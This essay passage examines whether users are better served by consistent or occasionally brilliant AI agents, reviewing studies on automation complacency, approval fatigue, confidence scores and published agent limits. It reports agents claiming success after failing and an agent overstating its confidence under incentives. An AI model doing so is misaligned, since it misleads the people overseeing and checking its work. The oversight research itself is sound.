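In the discussion of Filimonov's essay in *AI agents*, the commenter ramesh31 preferred "superhuman results 1 out of 10 times" to mediocre human results nine times out of ten. When another commenter asked what a superhuman flight booking would be, the reply was that the seats on either side of you are empty 10 percent of the time, and you land in the wrong country the other 90 percent. A third, klabb3, agreed that such an agent could be fine for low-stakes work with a person involved, such as artwork for a blog post, but asked whether anyone would want banking or flight controls to work that way.

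The joke is a fair objection to ramesh31. A flight booking can hardly be better than correct, so an erratic agent can't make up for its failed bookings with brilliant ones. Occasional brilliance is valuable only in work where an excellent result is worth far more than an adequate one.

Experiments suggest that ramesh31's taste is fairly common. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, ran nine studies with 4,820 participants on how people choose between forecasting methods, such as human judgment and an algorithm. Participants favored the method they thought was more likely to give a near-perfect answer. All else being equal, they preferred the method whose performance varied more. They were also less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when the outcome was hard to predict.

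Dietvorst and Bharti explain this by "diminishing sensitivity" to error, meaning each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. Suppose one forecaster is always off by 4 points, and another is exactly right half the time and off by 9 the other half. The second has the larger average error, 4.5 points. But if annoyance grows with the square root of the error, the first causes 2 units of annoyance every time and the second an average of only 1.5, so someone who feels this way will choose the second.

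Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes the result as a willingness to accept more very bad forecasts to get more very good ones. In another study that Chicago Booth describes, participants who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal stuck with human forecasts, even when they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst thinks people ask whether an algorithm can reach an ambitious target, when they should ask whether it beats the alternative.

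This finding suggests that users don't always want consistency. Whether they should prefer an occasionally brilliant agent depends on how much harm different errors do. The preference makes sense for a mathematician, because a proof that is nearly right may be worth little more than one that is badly wrong. A shop that orders stock from a forecast may lose far more from one huge error than from several small ones, so it should prefer the steady forecaster. The participants were choosing forecasts, which don't delete files or send refunds, so they might have been more cautious about agents.

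People can also be wrong about which method is brilliant more often. In the larger airline study by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model's forecasts were exactly right more often than the participants' were, but many people who had watched the model still chose to bet on their own forecasts.

Users of coding agents have even less evidence to judge by. Luu compares people who judge a model by one good result to gamblers with lucky socks, because results vary so much between runs. Max Bittker, who runs a startup that builds training environments for AI, told him it is easy for people to be amazed by what they think is a new model and then discover they were still using the old one.

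People don't seem to choose an agent by its average score. For several months, Luu's employer had free use of OpenAI's models, and GPT-5.5 was beating Anthropic's Opus models on most public benchmarks. Most of his colleagues still mainly used Claude. They may have chosen it because they remembered the times it solved something difficult, but habit or a better fit with their work would explain the choice equally well.

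## Does steady performance make users stop checking?

People tend to watch a machine less closely when it has worked well for a while, so they may miss the failures that still occur. Researchers call this automation complacency. This tendency is a serious objection to consistency as a goal, because users might be less alert with a consistent agent than with an erratic one.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency is generally defined as monitoring a machine less than one should and missing failures as a result. Agent A's user can therefore leave 80 kinds of task unchecked without being complacent, as long as she is right about A's limits.

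### The flight simulator experiments

The classic evidence comes from two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulator, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the main experiment, with 24 people, in more detail.

Participants had three jobs at once. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at the right level, and supervised a computer that monitored four engine gauges. The gauges showed 16 faults every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments. Usually a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault on the gauge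 and press a key.

For some participants, the computer's success rate stayed constant, at either 14 of the 16 faults caught in every ten minutes (87.5 percent) or nine (56.25 percent). For the others, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the computer was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

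In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly. After that, people with the variable computer caught significantly more of its failures for the rest of the two hours. Their detection rate passed 80 percent after 40 minutes, while the constant group's stayed low. The variable group did just as well with the joystick and the fuel, so it had not neglected those jobs to watch the gauges. The researchers switched off the computer's monitoring for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then improved but never caught up.

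The effect disappeared when people had only the gauges to watch. They then caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's success rate varied. This exception seldom applies to people who use agents, since they usually delegate a task so they can do something else. Experience may not protect them either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

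A high success rate may matter as much as a constant one. When other researchers repeated the experiment with an eye tracker, only the people whose computer always caught 87.5 percent of faults did worse than the rest. They also looked at the gauges less often on average, but this difference shrank over time, so inattention may not be the whole explanation. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, an experiment with 16 people, found no link between a machine's reliability and how much people's minds wandered.

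### Which agent does the objection apply to?

The "constant" computer in these experiments resembles Agent B more than Agent A. Its success rate was steady, but it failed at random. At the higher setting it missed one fault in eight, while B fails one task in ten. Nothing in the simulator was like A, which fails at the same kinds of task every time. So the experiments show that people are bad at watching for occasional random failures while they are busy, which is what B's user has to do to catch its mistakes.

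A's user still has some reason to worry. She may not know every kind of task that A fails, and an update can add new kinds. After hundreds of correct results, she will probably not be checking when the first wrong one appears.

An agent's user also has more time to catch a failure than the people in the simulator, who had only ten seconds. A wrong figure in a report stays there until someone finds it, but that helps only if the user reads the report before acting on it and recognises the mistake.

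### How well do people catch an agent's mistakes?

Programmers miss many of an agent's mistakes even when they check its work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others it contained an error that made the supplied tests fail, and on the remaining two an error that the tests did not reveal. The instructions warned participants that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

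Participants fixed only 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases they failed to fix, they rated their confidence in the code 4 or 5 out of 5. They did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to review its own work. One program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error, but participants had to think of that test themselves.

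Some of the results look like complacency. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. That suggests a single success can be enough to make people relax, but the 11 cases came from six people. Overall, participants fixed about 40 percent of silent errors, whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that round.

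A much larger experiment tested people who approve an agent's actions one at a time. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users check them. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding exercise and replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

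The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. The people who got through 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic check to replace these requests. Even so, 5 percent is so low that the true figure would have to be many times higher for this kind of approval to count as a safeguard. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying attention to what they approve.

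### Do experienced users pay less attention?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest study of how people supervise an agent in their own work. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

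A user who approves every command can stop Claude by refusing one. Once she lets it act without approval, she has to interrupt it instead. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

The higher interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users watch more closely, though they may. Suppose a user has a 5 percent chance of interrupting each stretch of work. If her turns double in length, because Claude no longer stops to ask permission or because she gives it bigger tasks, she will interrupt 9.75 percent of them (1 − 0.95²) without being any more attentive. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that new users approve each action partly because the product starts in that mode. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same figures as showing that experienced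 users don't intervene much more often, which is also fair, since the difference is four turns in a hundred.

About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, which suggests the user was following the work. Another 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These may be weaker evidence of checking, because a user can notice a delay without reading anything.

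The study didn't count the mistakes these users missed, so it can't show whether they are complacent. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff, whose interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Stepping in less often is sensible if the agent needs less help. But Claude also judged which sessions had succeeded, so some unnoticed failures may have counted as successes.

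On balance, a sensible change in how users check the agent explains the study's results better than neglect does. If people catch only one in twenty dangerous commands by the time they have seen 50 requests, users who stopped approving every command gave up very little protection.

### Knowing where the failures are

A user who knows a consistent agent's limits doesn't need to stay alert, while the user of an occasionally brilliant agent does. This is the best reply to the objection that steady performance makes users complacent.

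Imperfect checking therefore strengthens the case for A. In the earlier calculation, B's user caught every mistake, and 5-minute checks were worthwhile if a missed mistake took more than 80 minutes of her time. If she catches only 39 percent of mistakes, as the programmers did, checking is worthwhile only if a missed one takes more than about 157 minutes. At 120 minutes, she would save time by not checking. B would then take 1,200 minutes of her time per hundred tasks instead of 800, while A would still take 600 if its user knows all of its limits.

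Nobody seems to have tested this reply directly by comparing how well people supervise an agent with known limits and one that fails at random. The indirect evidence is encouraging. Players of the Marvin game learned simple limits fairly well, although they had nothing else to do. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research suggesting that people are more likely to become complacent about a highly reliable system when nobody explains how it behaves. After the first three tasks in the programming experiment, participants saw how their solutions had done. The share of silent errors they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent. They didn't do extra checks more often, but more of those checks exposed the error. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

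### Samples, warnings and automatic checks

Checking a sample of results takes less effort than checking them all, but it catches few random mistakes. B makes ten mistakes in every hundred tasks, so a user who carefully checks one result in ten will miss about nine of them. She mainly learns B's error rate.

Sampling works better for A because its failures repeat. Suppose an update breaks five of the 80 kinds of task that A used to do. Each random check has a one in 16 chance of hitting a broken kind, so she needs 47 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At one check for every ten tasks, that takes 470 tasks. If she instead checks each of the 80 kinds once, straight after the update, she finds all five. There seem to be no experiments on whether users of agents would keep up such a routine.

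Users can also check partway through a long run, before a mistake affects later steps. However, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes the dominant approach as confirmation at the end, where users inspect only the final result.

An agent's warnings could show a user when to pay attention. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. But if an agent usually warns its user about problems, she may take silence as a sign that all is well. The flight simulator carried this risk, because a red light came on when the computer caught a fault, but a green light stayed on when it missed one. Whether an agent's stated confidence is good enough to guide her is a separate problem.

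An automatic check has the best experimental support. In the Anthropic experiment, a separate program blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline over a session. Adding human review would have raised the total only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands that the program let through. But a command that deletes a database is much easier to recognise than a refund missing from a total, so this result is little evidence of how well an automatic check would catch silent failures in finished work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

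### Should an agent fail more often to keep people alert?

The variable computer kept people alert, but making an agent less consistent on purpose for that reason would do users more harm than good. People in the simulator could deal with a failure by pressing one key, whereas an agent's user has to do the failed task again.

Suppose B alternates between success rates of 90 and 60 percent, and this variation raises the share of mistakes its user catches from 39 to 80 percent. In a hundred tasks, B now fails 25 times. She redoes 20 tasks instead of about four, and misses five mistakes instead of six. She would also trust the agent less, as people do with machines whose errors they can't predict, and might stop using it. Her alertness may not last either, if one correct result is enough to end it.

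Mitchell and colleagues propose ways to keep people alert without making the agent worse. Developers could add friction at important moments so that users stop and think, and employers could rotate the people who supervise agents and train them to recognise fatigue. The proposals draw on older research into automation, but the paper is a position paper and doesn't test them on users of agents. Users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans and 3 percent of its permission requests, which gives some reason to think that people pay more attention when they face fewer and larger decisions. The difference could also just mean that plans are wrong more often.

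## What helps users to expect the right things of a deployed agent?

Agent A's user may give up on it before she learns which tasks not to give it. Developers can try to help her learn this sooner by telling her what to expect. But most of the methods researchers have tested improve how people feel about an AI system more than they improve decisions about when to rely on it.

### Why a modest promise can help

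The standard theory of disappointment comes from marketing. In *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*, Oliver (1980) proposed that customers' satisfaction depends on what they expected and on how the product compared with that expectation. The gap between the two, called disconfirmation, is positive when the product does better than expected and negative when it does worse. Satisfaction then affects customers' attitudes and what they intend to buy. Oliver's two-stage field study of flu inoculation supported the model, both for people who had the injection and for people who didn't.

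On this theory, a user who expects B to succeed 99 percent of the time will be disappointed if it succeeds 90 percent of the time, but a user who expects 80 percent will be pleased. An impressive demonstration can therefore hurt a product by raising expectations for every later run. Microsoft's guideline *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* advises designers to help users understand how often an AI system may make mistakes, and warns that unrealistic expectations can lead people to abandon the system.

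Promising as little as possible is a poor strategy, though. *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation*, a later laboratory experiment, found that people's opinion of a product's performance directly affected their satisfaction, in addition to any effect of their expectations. According to TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory*, people who expect something bad and get it are unlikely to be satisfied. A very modest promise may also discourage people from trying the agent.

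A list of the tasks an agent can do helps users more than an overall success rate. If A's developer promises 80 percent success, its user gets what she expected on average, but each failure can still surprise her. She sees no failures if the developer instead lists the 80 kinds of task that A can do and she keeps to them.

Earlier assistants rarely came with such a list. In 2016 Ewa Luger and Abigail Sellen interviewed 14 users of voice assistants such as Siri and found that their expectations differed greatly from what the assistants could do. Current agents are far more capable, but users can still ask for anything, and nothing on the screen shows what the agent can't do.

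### Warning people that an assistant is often wrong

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested three ways of preparing people for an assistant that was wrong half the time. The assistant worked inside a copy of an email program, where it highlighted sentences that seemed to request a meeting. Users could click a highlighted sentence to add the meeting to a calendar. In a pretest, people expected the assistant to be right about 75 percent of the time, and the researchers set its accuracy at 50 percent so that it would disappoint most of them.

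One group of participants saw a dial showing the assistant's accuracy as 50 percent. Others saw four example sentences with the assistant's decision on each, including one apparent mistake, or a slider for choosing more or fewer detections. Some saw a combination of these.

The first experiment measured only expectations, using answers from 116 people. Those who saw the dial expected accuracy to be 11 or 12 percentage points lower than those who didn't, but still above 50 percent. The examples made people feel they understood the assistant better, and the slider made them feel more in control.

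In the second experiment, 325 people dealt with 20 emails, using one of two versions of the assistant. Both made ten mistakes, but one made eight false alarms and missed two meeting requests, while the other made two false alarms and missed eight. People rated the version with more false alarms as 13 percentage points more accurate and were more willing to use it, although the researchers, like designers generally, had expected users to mind false alarms more. Kocielnik and colleagues think people minded them less because a false alarm was easy to ignore, while a missed request meant reading the email more carefully and typing in the meeting by hand.

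The result wouldn't carry over to an agent that booked the meetings itself, since each false alarm would put a meeting nobody asked for in someone's calendar. Its users might well prefer misses to false alarms.

Preparation raised acceptance only for the version that missed more requests. On a seven-point scale, people who had seen one of the three aids rated that version 5.2 on average, compared with 4.6 among people who had seen none. The comparison included only 81 people, 23 of whom had seen no aid. Preparation made no significant difference for the other version, which people found about as good as they had expected. This fits Oliver's theory, because those users had little disappointment to prevent.

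Participants who received the aids handled the emails about as well as those who did not, and took about as long. The dial gave people a more realistic idea of how often the assistant was wrong, but did not show them which emails it got wrong. The work was also easy enough to do without help, so knowing more about the assistant could have done little to improve the results.

The slider had the clearest effect on acceptance of the less popular version. But the researchers had fixed in advance which emails each version would get wrong, so moving the slider apparently changed nothing. If so, a control that didn't work made people more tolerant of the assistant's mistakes. That group had only 18 people, but larger experiments on forecasting also found that a little control did much to increase acceptance.

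### Letting users adjust the result

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) they looked for a remedy. Participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a standardised mathematics test and earned more for better predictions. They could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

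In the first study, with 288 people, 32 percent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76 percent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent when they could overrule half of the forecasts completely. A second study, with 816 people, varied how much people could adjust the forecasts.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model | Average adjustment they made |
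|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

People wanted some control over the forecasts but seemed not to care how much. Being able to move a forecast by 2 percentiles was nearly as attractive as being able to move it by 10, even though a 2-percentile change can correct very little of the error when the model is off by 17.5 on average.

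The third study showed that the effect can persist after people get feedback on their forecasts. After making ten forecasts and learning how accurate those were, more than 80 percent of participants still chose to use the model in some form for the next ten. Those who then adjusted the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, about the same as those who used them unchanged (18.2). People who could adjust them freely were off by 20.3, and people who relied on their own judgment by 24.5. So unlimited adjustments tended to make the forecasts worse, but people who made them still did better than people who ignored the model.

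Control improved decisions in these studies because it led participants to rely more on a model that was better than they were at almost everything they used it for. But Agent A always fails at 20 kinds of task, and a user who feels in control may be more inclined to give it those as well. The effect of a user's changes is also harder to limit. A forecast moved by 2 percentiles is still close to the model's, but changing one word in a contract or one line of a program can ruin it.

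### When is a confidence score useful?

A stated accuracy describes an agent's work as a whole, while a confidence score can show a user which individual results to check. To do this, the score must be higher for right results than for wrong ones, which is not the same as being calibrated.

If B reported 90 percent confidence after every run, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its reports wouldn't help a user choose which results to check. Suppose it reports 99 percent after 70 runs and 69 percent after the other 30, and is right that often in each group. It is still perfectly calibrated, but nine of its ten failures are among the 30 lower-confidence results. If a check takes 5 minutes and a missed mistake wastes 120, a user who checks only those 30 spends about 510 minutes per hundred tasks, compared with 800 for the first version of B and 600 for A.

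People can learn to correct a badly calibrated confidence score if it separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched coloured dots for a second, saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and then judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the confidence scores meant. For some people the scores were too high, for some too low, and for some reversed, so that the AI was more often right when it was less confident.

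Over 50 rounds, people given overconfident scores went from 55 to 87 percent correct, and people given underconfident scores went from 62 to 88 percent. Both groups ended up as accurate as those given ordinary scores. People given reversed scores reached only 69 percent on average, and 44 percent of them never really learned the pattern.

This is encouraging for users of overconfident agents, but the experiment made learning much easier than it would be at work. People found out immediately whether each judgment was correct. The scores also separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and users can't learn to interpret scores that barely separate the two. On the Princeton scale for discrimination, the experiment's scores would get more than 0.99, compared with 0.75 for the best agent on the dashboard.

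Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that a model's confidence can be little help in deciding when to rely on it. They used the confidence of a small model, GPT-5-mini, to choose between its answer and a person's on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. Even after they adjusted the confidence scores to match the model's actual success rate, this method raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 percent. One reason was that the model's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong. The other was that people were right and the model wrong on just 8.9 percent of questions, which limited the gain even a perfect choice could have produced.

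An agent's confidence scores may also get worse when it has something to gain from them. *The Confidence Game* (October 2026) compared the confidence an agent reported about mathematics questions when simply asked with the confidence it reported in a game about delegation. The agent was already overconfident by about 10 percentage points outside the game, and the game's incentives doubled this. The gap in average confidence between its right and wrong answers shrank from 29 points to 14. When it reported at least 90 percent confidence, it was right 87 percent of the time outside the game but only 74 percent inside it. An agent whose developer rewards it for getting users to accept its work might learn to overstate its confidence too.

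Even a useful confidence score doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues in which showing a model's confidence helped people trust it to the right degree, but wasn't enough to improve the decisions that the people and the model made together. People also need information the model lacks, because learning that the model's confidence is low helps them little if they are likely to be wrong about the same cases.

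### Do explanations help?

When an agent explains its answer as well as scoring it, the explanation often persuades people without making them better judges of the answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered first alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with an explanation too. The prediction made them more accurate. Adding the explanation didn't, although their confidence rose. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a similar result from Steyvers and colleagues. In their experiments with 301 people, longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

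Explanations don't always have this effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations didn't change how confident people were in their decisions, but the AI's stated certainty did. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* also cites work in which explanations helped people decide what to delegate by showing how the model's reasoning differed from their own. A user of Agent A might find a short statement of what it can't do more useful than a long explanation of why it did something.

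### Reviewing the plan before the agent acts

Some agents show their user a plan and wait for approval before they start. Reviewing the plan ought to help, since changing a line in it is much easier than reversing a payment. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and a simulated assistant that exchanged currency, paid a credit card bill, arranged a television repair, set alarms, booked flights and planned a trip to Japan. Some participants could edit the assistant's plans, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both and some could do neither. The plans for the first three tasks had flaws, and the plans for the other three were correct.

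Being able to edit a plan made people no better at judging whether to trust it. Among those who couldn't edit, between 79 and 97 percent trusted each of the flawed plans. That trust was partly justified, because the agent usually paid the credit card bill anyway. But at least 80 percent also trusted the currency plan, which never worked without editing because it put two transactions into one step and the agent could carry out only one action per step. Even people who could edit the plan got both transactions done only 10 to 13 percent of the time.

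Editing also made good plans worse. The three correct plans started with the top rating of 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. Across all six tasks, the plans were slightly worse when people could edit them.

Approving each action helped with one task, the Japan trip. The plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, which reviewing the plan could not have caught. When people could step in during the work, the share of correct trips rose from about 5 percent to more than 20 percent. On average across the six tasks, though, neither reviewing the plan nor approving actions reliably produced more correct results, and both increased users' mental load.

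The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, and current agents write much better plans. Because more of their plans are correct to begin with, editing is more likely to do harm, and the remaining flaws are probably harder to see. On the other hand, the participants had imaginary bank accounts and holidays, whereas users of Claude Code, who reject 39 percent of its plans, know their own projects and have a reason to read carefully.

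### What should an agent do after a mistake?

After a mistake, an agent can apologise, explain what happened, promise to do better or keep quiet. Most experiments on this have used robots. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people each assembled six puzzles with a robot arm that failed on three of them. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or moved as if it were holding a piece it had failed to pick up. Afterwards it carried on as if nothing had happened, apologised because "something might have gone wrong", or apologised and named the mistake. When it named a mistake that needed fixing, it also fixed it.

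People's trust in the robot fell from 6.7 to 5.7 on a seven-point scale after its first failure. When the robot misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, people trusted it more if it admitted the problem than if it ignored it. A vague admission worked about as well as a precise one with a repair. When the robot froze, admitting the problem made no difference to trust, perhaps because the robot was already working again.

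The experiment is also one of the few direct tests of whether people prefer consistent failures. A third of the participants saw the same failure three times, as Agent A's user would, and the rest saw three different ones. The paper's abstract reports that repeated failures did less damage to trust and perceived intelligence, but the tests in the paper found no significant difference in trust. After the second failure, people who had seen different failures rated the robot less intelligent than the others did, but this difference had gone by the third. Only 18 people saw repeated failures, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, it gives little support to the idea that users will forgive Agent A simply because it always fails the same way.

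*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), summarising earlier experiments with robots, reports that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective at restoring trust as failures accumulate, and that breaking a promise reduces trust more than failing after a simpler response. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes the evidence on these strategies as mixed and cites work in which none of them brought trust back to its original level. A promise would be the worst choice for Agent A, which will fail at the same task next time and so would break its promise every time its user gave it another chance.

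*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people broadly prefer a chatbot's apology to explain the mistake. In the study, a user pointed out an error and the chatbot gave one scripted reply. But participants didn't agree on what makes a good apology when the chatbot had made something up.

These studies mostly measure how people feel about a machine after it has failed. More trust is useful only if the machine is reliable, and a charming apology from an erratic agent could lead the user to stop checking its work. An apology helps the user decide what to do next if it identifies a limit they didn't know about, such as "I can't compare prices in different currencies". An agent can admit a mistake only if it detects it, and the agents that Sediqin and colleagues tested often reported success after failing.

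### Stating what the agent can do

The most direct way to make an agent like A useful is to publish its limits. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test how a system performs on particular groups of cases and tell users the results. A's developer could test each of the 100 kinds of task once so that users don't each have to.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed format for such a statement. A bank would describe how much an agent does without a person, the conditions it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls that contain it. The bank would claim that the agent is reliable only within those limits. Each part has to be specific enough that a test could prove it wrong. If the bank claims that staff approve every important action, for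 example, a record of people approving things by reflex would count against it. A record like that of Anthropic's testers, who let most of the dangerous commands through, would probably fail the test.

Under the proposal, a good average does not make up for failing a critical safety requirement, which fits the preference for a consistently reliable agent over an occasionally brilliant one. But the proposal is a working draft for banks, their suppliers and regulators, and nobody has shown that ordinary users would read such a document or act on it. Participants in the email experiment spent about 15 seconds looking at a single dial, slider or set of examples.

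### Refusing a task or handing it to a person

Users don't have to remember an agent's limits if the agent turns down what it can't do. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reviews suspicious trades. It closes low-risk alerts itself and passes on any that involve a restricted security or an unfamiliar pattern.

A needless handover is a kind of false alarm that takes much longer to deal with than a highlighted sentence in an email. In the earlier airline example, a staff member needs 30 minutes to handle a refund request. If a wrong decision by the agent would waste 120 minutes, the agent should hand over any request it has more than a 25 percent chance of getting wrong. If a mistake would waste 600 minutes, the threshold falls to 5 percent. An agent that can't tell its good runs from its bad ones can't apply this rule, so the developer has to choose in advance which kinds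 of request it hands over.

Hsu and colleagues consider the handover to a person the risky moment for agents that do a whole task and ask for help when unsure. That person may not have followed the work, and has to find out what the agent has already done before deciding what to do next. A good handover would therefore include a record of completed actions as well as the unanswered question.

Refusals can also annoy people. Salesforce's *Your AI Agent Works, But Do Your Users Think It's Worth It?* describes an employee who asks an agent about the company's expenses policy and gets directions to the document. The agent has no access to the policy, so this is the correct response, but the employee still has to look up the answer and might conclude that the agent is useless.

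Salesforce studied 2,000 conversations between users and agents and sorted the failures by their effect on the user.

| Level | What goes wrong | Examples | What Salesforce does about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | The agent fails outright or breaks the user's trust | Wrong facts, no answer, claiming to have done something it hasn't | Doesn't release the agent, or withdraws it |
| P1 | The user doesn't get what she asked for | Ignoring earlier information, misunderstanding the request | Doesn't offer it to more people |
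| P2 | The result is usable but hardly worth the effort | Slow or long-winded answers, sending the user elsewhere | Expects people to stop using it until this improves |

The ranking puts silent failures at the top and polite refusals at the bottom, which roughly matches the cost model. Salesforce advises developers to state an agent's scope clearly and direct other requests elsewhere, but it also counts sending users elsewhere as a failure. Developers face a tradeoff, because an agent with narrow limits will have fewer P0 failures but more P2 failures than one that attempts everything.

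Salesforce's *Why Technical Accuracy is the Wrong Metric for Agent Success* adds that nearly one in seven conversations logged as successful had failed the user. This evidence is closer to everyday use than the experiments on expectations, control and apologies, in which recruited participants did tasks set by researchers. But it is a vendor's own account, and Salesforce doesn't explain how it chose the conversations or decided which had failed. It also gives no figures showing that users leave because of P2 failures, or that stating an agent's scope makes them stay.

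### Undo, and notice of updates

An undo button reduces the time lost to each mistake, though not the number of mistakes. If it cut the time lost to a missed mistake from 120 minutes to 40, B's user could stop checking and lose 400 minutes per hundred tasks, compared with 600 for A's user. So a developer who can't make an erratic agent more predictable may still be able to make it the better choice.

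An undo feature helps only with mistakes that someone notices in time and that the software can reverse. An agent can restore an earlier version of a document, for example, but it can't take back an email that a customer has already read. Developers could let agents take reversible actions without asking and require approval before permanent ones, which would also give users fewer requests to read.

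A's user relies on knowing its limits, so she also needs to know when they change. Hsu and colleagues propose that a bank's claim about an agent should expire after a set period or when something important changes, such as the model, the tools or the agent's access to data. Under their proposal, some changes cancel the claim altogether, some call for some new tests, and others don't matter.

The earlier example from Marvin's game shows how much a good notice could be worth. An update to A fixed ten kinds of task and broke five, and a user who didn't know this earned $2.20 per hundred tasks instead of $3.20. She would have earned $3.00 straight away if the developer had listed the five broken kinds, and $3.40 if the list had also included the ten repaired ones. To write that list, the developer has to rerun the old tests on the new version. An announcement that only says the model has changed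 is less useful, but it gives her a reason to check each kind of task once before she trusts A with it again.
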